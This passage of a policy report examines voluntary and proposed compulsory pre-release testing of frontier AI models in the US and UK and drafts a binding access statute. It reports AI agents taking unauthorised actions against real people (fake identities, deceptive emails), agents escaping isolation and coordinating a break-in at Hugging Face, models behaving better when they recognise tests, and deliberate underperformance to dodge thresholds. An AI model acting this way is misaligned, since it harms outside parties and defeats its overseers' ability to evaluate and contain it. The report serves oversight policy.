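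The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer that offered the model for two days would still comply. The period ends when trusted partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does, so officials could in principle have longer to find problems before a general release. Even so, 30 days is short compared with the roughly three months the Dunlop committee took to review a major drug submission.

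The classified test covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not meet the threshold, although CAISI can test for such risks under its own agreements.

The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use the order as the legal basis for a licence, though Congress could still create one. The law firm Cooley points out in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* that the order creates no new civil liability either, so a company that does not take part breaks no rule.

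Staying out may still become difficult. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, warned clients that voluntary schemes with broad participation tend to become the standard of care that others expect, and that companies outside them may face informal pressure. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to the vice president, wrote that the industry still feared a voluntary system would become mandatory. That could happen without a vote in any legislature if customers or insurers came to expect participation.

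### A framework that outsiders cannot read

According to Stanciuc, a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished by its deadline. On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to the framework. Two days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration did not plan to publish it.

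Nolan pieced together some of the contents from press reports and people familiar with the meeting. The framework reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer doesn't release) that are state of the art and present a national security risk. One of Nolan's sources said officials had not clearly defined either term. Several officials from different parts of the administration run the review, rather than a single agency. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's own employees have limited access.

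On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework's text (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had already argued that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours lighter regulation, objected to the arrangement as a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers worried that customers would come to prefer models that looked government-approved.

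There is a reasonable case for classifying the hacking test itself. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them to avoid being covered, and a foreign government could learn what American officials can detect. But neither risk is a reason to keep the procedure secret, including how long reviews last and what officials do when they find a problem. The FDA publishes the results of its consultations on genetically modified foods, which are also voluntary.

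Secrecy also prevents outsiders from calculating the scheme's coverage. EPA published the list of chemicals that needed a sponsor, and Denison used it to find the ones that companies had neglected. The public doesn't know how many AI models are covered, or how many of the covered models developers have submitted. Ropes & Gray adds that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold.

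### Which companies and models are missing

The table shows how seven large American companies appear in the main federal schemes.

| Company | White House pledges, 2023 | CAISI agreement by May 2026 | Meeting on the August framework | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, Nvidia | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
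| xAI, now part of SpaceX | No | Yes | Not named | Yes |

Every company in the table takes part in at least one arrangement, but only three appear in all four columns. Counting companies also misses the most important gap, which is open-weight models that anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. According to Nolan's sources, the August framework appears to leave these models out, and even companies that make them are unsure whether they could submit one. The gap includes models from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose releases are close behind the most capable American models.

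Government testers do not need permission to examine an open-weight model once it is public, but if they find something dangerous, the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer of a closed model can tighten its safeguards or withdraw it after launch. Testing before release therefore matters more for open-weight models than for closed models of the same capability, yet the framework seems to omit open-weight models.

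### What testers receive and what they may publish

Testers can learn much more from a model whose safeguards are off, because a refusal shows that the safeguard worked, not what the model could do without it. The CAISI agreements allow for such testing, and AISI has done it. In July 2026, AISI ran cybersecurity evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important cyber safeguards turned off.

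The models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. AISI disclosed this itself, and said the actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not 19 separate incidents. It is now building network controls and live monitoring. The episode shows that government testers can get deep access, and that they need strong containment before they use it.

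Timing limits what testers can do with their findings. American officials reportedly asked companies for models as close to launch as possible. A nearly finished model is a better guide than an early version to what customers will get. But a developer that has announced a launch date and has customers waiting will find it harder to retrain the model if testers object.

How much testers can publish varies. The two institutes' joint reports of 2024 described their methods and results in detail. Under the June order, the government's access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, and officials share their classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Companies reasonably want their trade secrets protected, and publishing details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. But if officials publish nothing even after the flaw is fixed, customers cannot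 tell whether a model did well in official testing, did badly, or was never tested.

### How British testers lost access

In September 2026 AISI lost access to new American models, although no company announced that it was leaving the voluntary arrangement. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported on 9 September that this was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described the exclusion as the company's decision.

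Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an unnamed official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The official said the policy applied to every new frontier model and aimed to secure American systems before partners received the models.

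On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). That was 17 days after the first report, but the interruption was probably longer, since the institute already lacked access to Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, 32 days before the reversal. The reversal allowed companies to share their models again but did not require them to.

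Anthropic had no published legal duty to follow the request, but earlier in the year the government had blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stan. A company that officials have already compelled may treat their next request as close to an order. The British government had nothing comparable to offer or threaten.

A count of agreements would not have shown any of this, just as EPA's total of orphan chemicals did not show that sponsors had left and been replaced. A better measure would be the monthly share of major releases that AISI tested beforehand. Withdrawals were hard to count even for the press. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes the September news as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, while Stan's report names only Mythos 5.1.

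### The September accord and its deadlines

A review held shortly before release would not have covered most of the year's serious AI incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation involving an unreleased model. At a conference in August, OpenAI researchers traced the agents' coordination back to early May. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had breached other companies' systems during testing. A developer can run a model internally for months, and the August framework limits employees' use of the model only during the government's review.

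The accord of 29 September, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is aimed more directly at this problem. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* divides its requirements into four layers: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The controls should track a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and keep it from hacking into other systems. A committee of independent directors then reviews the company's progress. None of these layers involves giving a model to government testers.

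The White House announced no way of enforcing the accord, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute called it in many ways a positive step that left other questions unanswered.

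The accord originally had no dates. A White House task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October and told companies to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the six companies had accepted. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them in full.

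| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Announce a dated roadmap for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | January 2027 |

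Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor or announced a roadmap by the end of the year, but the other commitments will be harder to judge. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the last commitment is only to "aim" to hold a meeting. The minimum standards are internal, so outside audits could change as little as they seem to have under Responsible Care.

### What testing by consent has achieved

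The best argument for the voluntary regime is its speed. Officials designed the August framework within about 60 days of the order, and companies agreed to it the same week. By contrast, the cyber incident reporting rule that Congress ordered in 2022 was still not in force in November 2026. New AI models can appear every few weeks, so a rule that took four years to write would be out of date when it took effect unless officials could revise it quickly. When the accord was signed, Vice President JD Vance defended working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

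Testers may also get better access when developers consent than when the law merely requires it. They need a developer's engineers to explain the system, switch off safeguards and share what they already know about its weaknesses. If the law required only access to the model, a company that resented the process could hand over the model and withhold that help. But developers' trust depends on who does the testing. Ropes & Gray expects some foreign developers to hesitate before giving an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency, and a bill in Congress would give the work to a civilian body instead.

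Voluntary access has also given governments time to build up skilled staff. AISI has been getting into complex models since 2023, something Trump told reporters in September was very hard for outsiders to do. Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. If access becomes compulsory, Britain will already have people who know how to use it, much as it had the Dunlop committee's experienced staff when drug licensing began.

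In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of the systems the agent was using, and CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws after its launch, so the example supports continued testing as much as testing before release. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but CAISI could not have required it to do so if the company had disputed the finding or delayed the work.

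## Drafting a binding access rule for AI models

CAISI and AISI cannot make a developer hand over a model or fix a flaw. Several laws already bind developers, but none requires them to submit every new model for official testing before release. In 2026 members of Congress wrote bills that would go further, and a British parliamentary committee found the same gap in UK law.

### What existing laws require

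The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. It presumes that a general-purpose model could cause large-scale harm if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Act as adopted let the Commission enforce them from 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

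The Commission can demand documents and, if these do not answer its questions, access to the model itself. It can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials can inspect a particular model when they have a reason to, but a developer does not have to wait for an inspection before each release.

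California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to give access to models before release. The reporting deadline is 15 days under California's law as first passed and 72 hours under New York's. The American Enterprise Institute considers disclosure the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe California's law as a way to gather evidence for later policies, and think the state will also need stronger independent evaluation.

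### From the July break-in to the December bills

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

Legislators used the break-in to argue for new and old bills. On 23 July two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which Baeza Garcia linked directly to the attack in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Senators Hawley and Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" when they demanded a vote on a 2025 evaluation bill, Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol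 Hill* (2026).

The most detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act, also appeared on 23 July. Its sponsor is the Republican Jay Obernolte, and the Democrat Lori Trahan is among the cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The two had published a broader draft in June that already included incident reporting and independent verification (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). As with the power grid law, much of the text existed before the accident that drew attention to it.

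The July version covered any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office sets out three tiers. Every covered developer would publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. Those with $10 billion of spending and revenue above $5 billion would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, a private body that could see their unredacted records at any time. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts roughly five companies in the top tier.

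Pressure for a law grew in early September, when current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about existential risks. On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress for binding national rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that its list included compulsory alignment evaluations before deployment and written notice when a model gets around security controls, and cautioned that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. The next day, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a Senate bill might appear within a week.

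The Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating that bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's main terms: a duty to design against catastrophic risks, a government power to block a release, a right to challenge the block in court, and an override of state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts.

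The bill did not appear. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that his chamber would not act before the election, and President Trump dismissed warnings of an AI takeover as a hoax. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September the chance to act before the midterms was "essentially shut". On 29 September they quoted Cruz as saying that the parties had no agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. That week Senator Warner tried to pass a bill requiring access 45 days before release, but a Republican objection blocked it. Legislators in 2026 had a focusing event and a leading company asking for rules, but they still disagreed about the main terms, whereas legislators after the 2003 blackout had an agreed text.

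In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, it would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would in effect leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now. The July text of the FRONTIER Act used the same harm figures and also gave Commerce sole power to restrict models on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

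Congress has moved further since the midterms, and Democrats are due to take control in January. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills that were under consideration by 4 December.

| Bill | Who examines models | Power over release | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside companies, before internal or external use | Commerce secretary can block | Two Democrats, one Republican |
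| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval required | Senator Schiff, a Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Government can block; no binding federal safety standards | Trahan; Obernolte not formally on it |

None of them overrides stronger state laws, unlike the July version of FRONTIER. California legislators introduced their own bills on 7 December, including a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

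### Britain's missing power

On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British AI law in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The second is the lack of statutory powers for model access. The committee praised AISI's work but noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release. AISI had found this out in September, when it lost access to new American models. AISI's directors published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) at the end of November. On 5 December the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for independent researchers to have access before commercial release.

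The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing the next day. He said that frontier developers are concentrated in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to the technology it needs for its own defence if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). The government prefers to seek common safeguards through its G20 presidency in 2027, but it has not ruled out a law. The AI minister said in October that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026).

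Reynolds's argument is stronger against a limit on development than against a month of testing. But a developer could still launch late in Britain or skip it, because Britain is a much smaller market than the EU. The EU's size helps it demand chemical data from foreign manufacturers. A British duty would need to apply only to sales in Britain. If it covered releases elsewhere, a repeat of the White House's September request could leave a developer unable to obey both governments. If ministers think a sales rule is too risky, they could begin by refusing to buy untested models for public services. The National Health Service gave the Dunlop committee similar leverage over drug companies.

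### A statute with its own starting date

The draft rule discussed here is a statute on access that Congress could write, drawing on the history of earlier regimes. An executive order would be quicker, but a later president could withdraw it, as happened to the compulsory test reports of 2024. The June order's own terms also prevent it from being used as the basis for a licence.

The draft rule lets CAISI demand access without first showing that a model is dangerous. EPA could not do the equivalent under its old chemical testing law, and it often needed test data before it could demand any. The basic duty to provide access starts 90 days after enactment, on terms written into the statute. The Commerce Department then has until 180 days after enactment to write more detailed terms, the same period as in the FRONTIER Act. If it misses the deadline, the statutory terms stay in force.

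This is a hammer clause, and it avoids the delay that has kept cyber incident reporting voluntary since 2022. It is also much faster than the SAFE AI Act, most of which would take effect after 18 months. The drawback is that the rule will be crude at first. Pipeline operators had good reason to complain about the instructions TSA wrote in a hurry, so the draft rule lets Commerce replace every detail except the duty to give access.

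If Congress would not make access compulsory immediately, it could pass a voluntary scheme with a trigger that would make access compulsory later. For example, the trigger could be that developers release two covered models within 12 months without full testing. A trigger based on the percentage of models fully tested would be less reliable, because with ten releases a year a single refusal would cut the rate from 100 to 90 per cent. Officials would also have to publish a list of covered models, or no one outside government could tell whether the trigger had been met.

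### Which models the rule covers

Computing power, company finances and tested capability are the main candidates for the threshold.

| Threshold | Ease of measurement | Closeness to the risk | Room for avoidance | Cost of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Easy: developers plan it before training | Weak: efficient models do more with less | Train a small model on a larger one's answers | Low, if officials can lower it as well as raise it |
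| Revenue and spending | Easy: accounts show both | Weakest: says little about the model | Divide work between companies | Low, on the same condition |
| Tested capability | Hard: someone must test the model first | Close | Make the model do badly on the test | Moderate: experts must agree on new tests |

The draft rule starts with a threshold for the computing power used to train a model, because officials need to know which models are coming before anyone can test them. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, as in the American bills. The rule has no revenue test, because a company with little revenue can build a dangerous model and the cost of computing already excludes most small firms. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million.

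That figure will fall as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, a model as capable as one that took 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 2027 would take only 0.8 × 10²⁶ in 2028 and would escape the rule. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the regulator raise its thresholds but not lower them. The draft rule allows both. It also lets CAISI name a smaller model if tests or other evidence suggest dangerous capabilities, much as the road safety regulator names the companies that must report crashes.

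### Access before internal use and before release

A rule that applied only at release would leave models unchecked while employees use them for months beforehand. In a 16 September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked senators for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. British drug companies faced two similar checks in the 1960s, one before trials on patients and another before sale.

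The draft rule has three stages. Developers notify CAISI before starting any training run they expect to cross the threshold. They then give CAISI ten days' access before staff or automated agents use the model outside an isolated test environment, and 30 days' access before release. Early notice matters, as it does in clinical trials, because a developer has to register before it knows whether the result will be embarrassing.

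Even these stages might not have prevented the July break-in, because the agents escaped during an evaluation. More testing could give agents more chances to escape, and AISI's own tests that month led to unauthorised actions against real people. The draft rule therefore requires developers and CAISI to meet a containment standard before either gives a covered model internet access.

### Enough testers for frequent releases

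Critics will say that governments have too few testers and that a month is too long in an industry that releases models every few weeks. The number of models under review at once equals the number submitted per day times the number of days each review takes. Suppose five developers each release a covered model every six weeks, and each review needs 15 testers.

| Length of review | Models under review at once | Testers needed |
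|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3.6 | 54 |
| 45 days | 5.4 | 80 |
| 90 days | 10.7 | 161 |
| 30 days for new models, 7 for modified ones | 1.7 | 26 |

The last row applies if two thirds of releases are modified versions of models CAISI has already tested. These figures leave out the shorter checks before internal use, but they show that the task is manageable. AISI alone has more than a hundred technical experts, although they have other work. The draft rule adopts the mixed timetable and charges developers a fee for each review. American drug companies have helped pay for FDA reviews through such fees since 1992.

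Congress could give the work to private verification organisations, as two of the December bills would. But an evaluator that depends on the developer for business has a reason to be lenient, and outside certification seems to have achieved little under Responsible Care. The draft rule lets CAISI hire private testers, but CAISI chooses them and pays them from the fees.

### Getting the developer's help

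Under the draft rule, testers must receive versions of the model with and without its safeguards, the developer's own test results, records of how the model behaved in internal use, and access to an engineer who can answer questions.

The 30-day period starts only when testers have working access to every item, so a developer that wants to launch on time has a reason to help. Sponsors of clinical trials complied far better when they had to satisfy a reviewer before getting something they wanted. So that developers can be candid, CAISI may not penalise them solely because of information they volunteer beyond the required list. European aviation law similarly protects people who report their own mistakes.

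A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Official car emissions figures similarly drifted far from emissions in real driving. Records of internal use help because the model produced them while doing real work. Testers can also check whether the model's behaviour changes when they make a test more realistic. Neither method would reliably catch a consistently deceptive model, so a clean result should count as limited evidence and CAISI should keep testing after release.

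### Power to delay a release

Under the draft rule, a developer may release its model when the 30 days end unless CAISI takes a single 15-day extension, with written reasons, or the commerce secretary orders a delay. This is a middle course between giving officials only the power to advise, which lets a developer ignore them, and requiring a licence, as in the MONITOR Act, which lets a slow agency hold up the whole industry.

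The opposite default, a ban on unreviewed models, might make developers lobby for more testers, as the landfill bans gave companies a reason to want EPA to finish on time. But an administration could then stop releases by doing nothing, and Congress might postpone the ban if it seemed too harsh.

Delay orders follow the FRONTIER Act's timetable. A provisional order can last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary can renew a final order only with a new finding. The developer gets a fast hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. British drug licensing had to include similar rights once officials could keep a product off the market. Most models would never reach this stage, so the hearings should not slow ordinary reviews.

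FRONTIER's legal test requires a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, wording that suits a model already in use better than an unreleased one. The draft rule changes the test so that, to issue a provisional order, the secretary would need evidence that releasing the model would create such a risk.

### Leaks and a public register

Developers have reason to worry that testers will leak trade secrets or lose the model weights. The draft rule keeps the weights on the developer's computers, where government staff run their tests, and makes unauthorised disclosure a crime. Placing government staff inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would make this easier.

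The public should be able to find out whether a review took place. In the chemical testing Challenge, confidentiality claims hid some free-riding companies. CAISI would therefore keep a public register of each covered model, the dates of its review and any order to delay its release. It would publish a summary of its findings within 60 days of release but could withhold details of a flaw for up to six months while the developer fixed it. Outsiders could use the register to calculate coverage, which they cannot do under the August framework.

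### Open-weight and foreign models

The draft rule gives testers 45 days with an open-weight model before release, because the developer cannot recall it once it is out. This delay would put American open-weight developers at a disadvantage against Chinese ones, whom CAISI cannot compel to wait. Congress can reduce that disadvantage by regulating the companies that bring foreign models to market. The draft rule treats the first large cloud company to offer a foreign model as its importer, much as European chemicals law makes the importer register a substance. That company has to give CAISI 45 days with the model before selling access to it.

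Individuals could still download the weights on the first day, because copies of a model don't have to pass through customs as a drum of solvent does. The importer's duty would therefore slow commercial use without preventing misuse. For foreign open-weight models, early testing mainly gives the government time to prepare defences.

### Review dates and state laws

The access duty has no end date, because a sunset clause would let anyone who could block renewal end the rule, as with the cybersecurity sharing law. But any terms that Commerce writes expire after two years unless the department publishes an independent evaluation and renews them. If they expire, the statute's original terms return.

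Federal override of state law helped defeat general data breach bills, and it could also defeat a binding access rule for AI models, since safety groups fear losing stronger state laws. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" when she announced it (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

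The draft rule overrides state law on only one point. States must accept a CAISI review and cannot require a second test of the same model before release. They can still require incident reports and published frameworks, and impose liability for harm. This spares developers fifty separate reviews, the most expensive kind of duplication, without removing any duty in the three existing state laws.

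### Penalties that officials will use

The FRONTIER Act would set most fines at up to $1 million per violation per day, or up to $10 million per day for defying an emergency order. Suppose a developer skips the 30-day review for a new model that earns $20 million a day. It would collect $600 million before the review would have ended, while the fine for a single continuing violation would be at most $30 million, or $300 million if the developer was defying an emergency order. The draft rule sets the fine at twice the model's revenue during the violation, which is $1.2 billion in this case, with a minimum of $10 million a day for models that earn little.

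Large fines don't deter companies if officials never impose them, as American clinical trials have shown. The draft rule therefore adds a sanction that needs no prosecution. CAISI gives each model a number when its review ends, and federal departments and large cloud companies may not buy or host a covered model without one. Journals got clinical trials registered in the same way, by refusing to publish unregistered ones.

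### Limits of the historical comparison

A review of an AI model goes out of date faster than a drug licence. A medicine keeps the same ingredients after approval, but a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools in a week, and customers can combine it with other software in ways that testers did not foresee. The draft rule requires a seven-day check of substantial modifications, but developers will argue about what counts as substantial.

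Drug reviewers also had a clearer idea of what they were looking for. Animal toxicity predicted harm to patients imperfectly, but doctors broadly agreed on what counted as harm. AI evaluators still disagree about what their tests should measure. They can identify a specific danger in a model, but they can't reliably conclude that it is safe unless someone thought of the right test.

Another difference is that the Dunlop committee had no use for a secret drug, while an intelligence agency might want a model's hacking ability for itself and so delay telling others about it. This is a good reason to have CAISI conduct the reviews instead of the NSA, and to let the NSA contribute only its classified tests.

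### One model from training to release

Suppose the president signs the draft rule on 1 March 2027, so the duty starts on 30 May. Commerce misses its 28 August deadline for setting detailed terms, and the statutory terms stay in force. Alderney, an invented American developer, is building a closed model called Heron.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14 June 2027 | Alderney notifies CAISI that it will train Heron with 4 × 10²⁶ operations |
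| 6 September | CAISI begins its ten-day check |
| 16 September | Alderney's staff start using Heron in their work |
| 1 October | Alderney submits the release version, but testers cannot turn off its safeguards |
| 4 October | Engineers solve the problem and the 30-day clock starts |
| 22 October | Testers get past the safeguard against help with biological weapons |
| 1 November | Alderney submits a stronger safeguard |
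| 3 November | The 30 days end and CAISI takes its 15-day extension |
| 12 November | The new safeguard holds, and CAISI ends the review and issues a number |
| 13 November | Alderney releases Heron |
| 12 January 2028 | CAISI's summary is due |

Alderney had hoped to launch on 31 October, 30 days after its first submission. It launched 13 days late, and its own faulty submission caused three days of the delay. At $20 million a day, the delay postponed $260 million of revenue. Alderney could have reduced that cost by giving testers the safeguards earlier, while it was still using Heron internally.

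If the new safeguard had failed, the secretary could have issued a provisional order when the extension ended on 18 November, keeping Heron off the market until 2 January 2028. Alderney could have ended the order sooner by fixing the model or persuading a judge that the evidence was too weak. Otherwise, the secretary would have needed a written finding to keep Heron off the market after that date.
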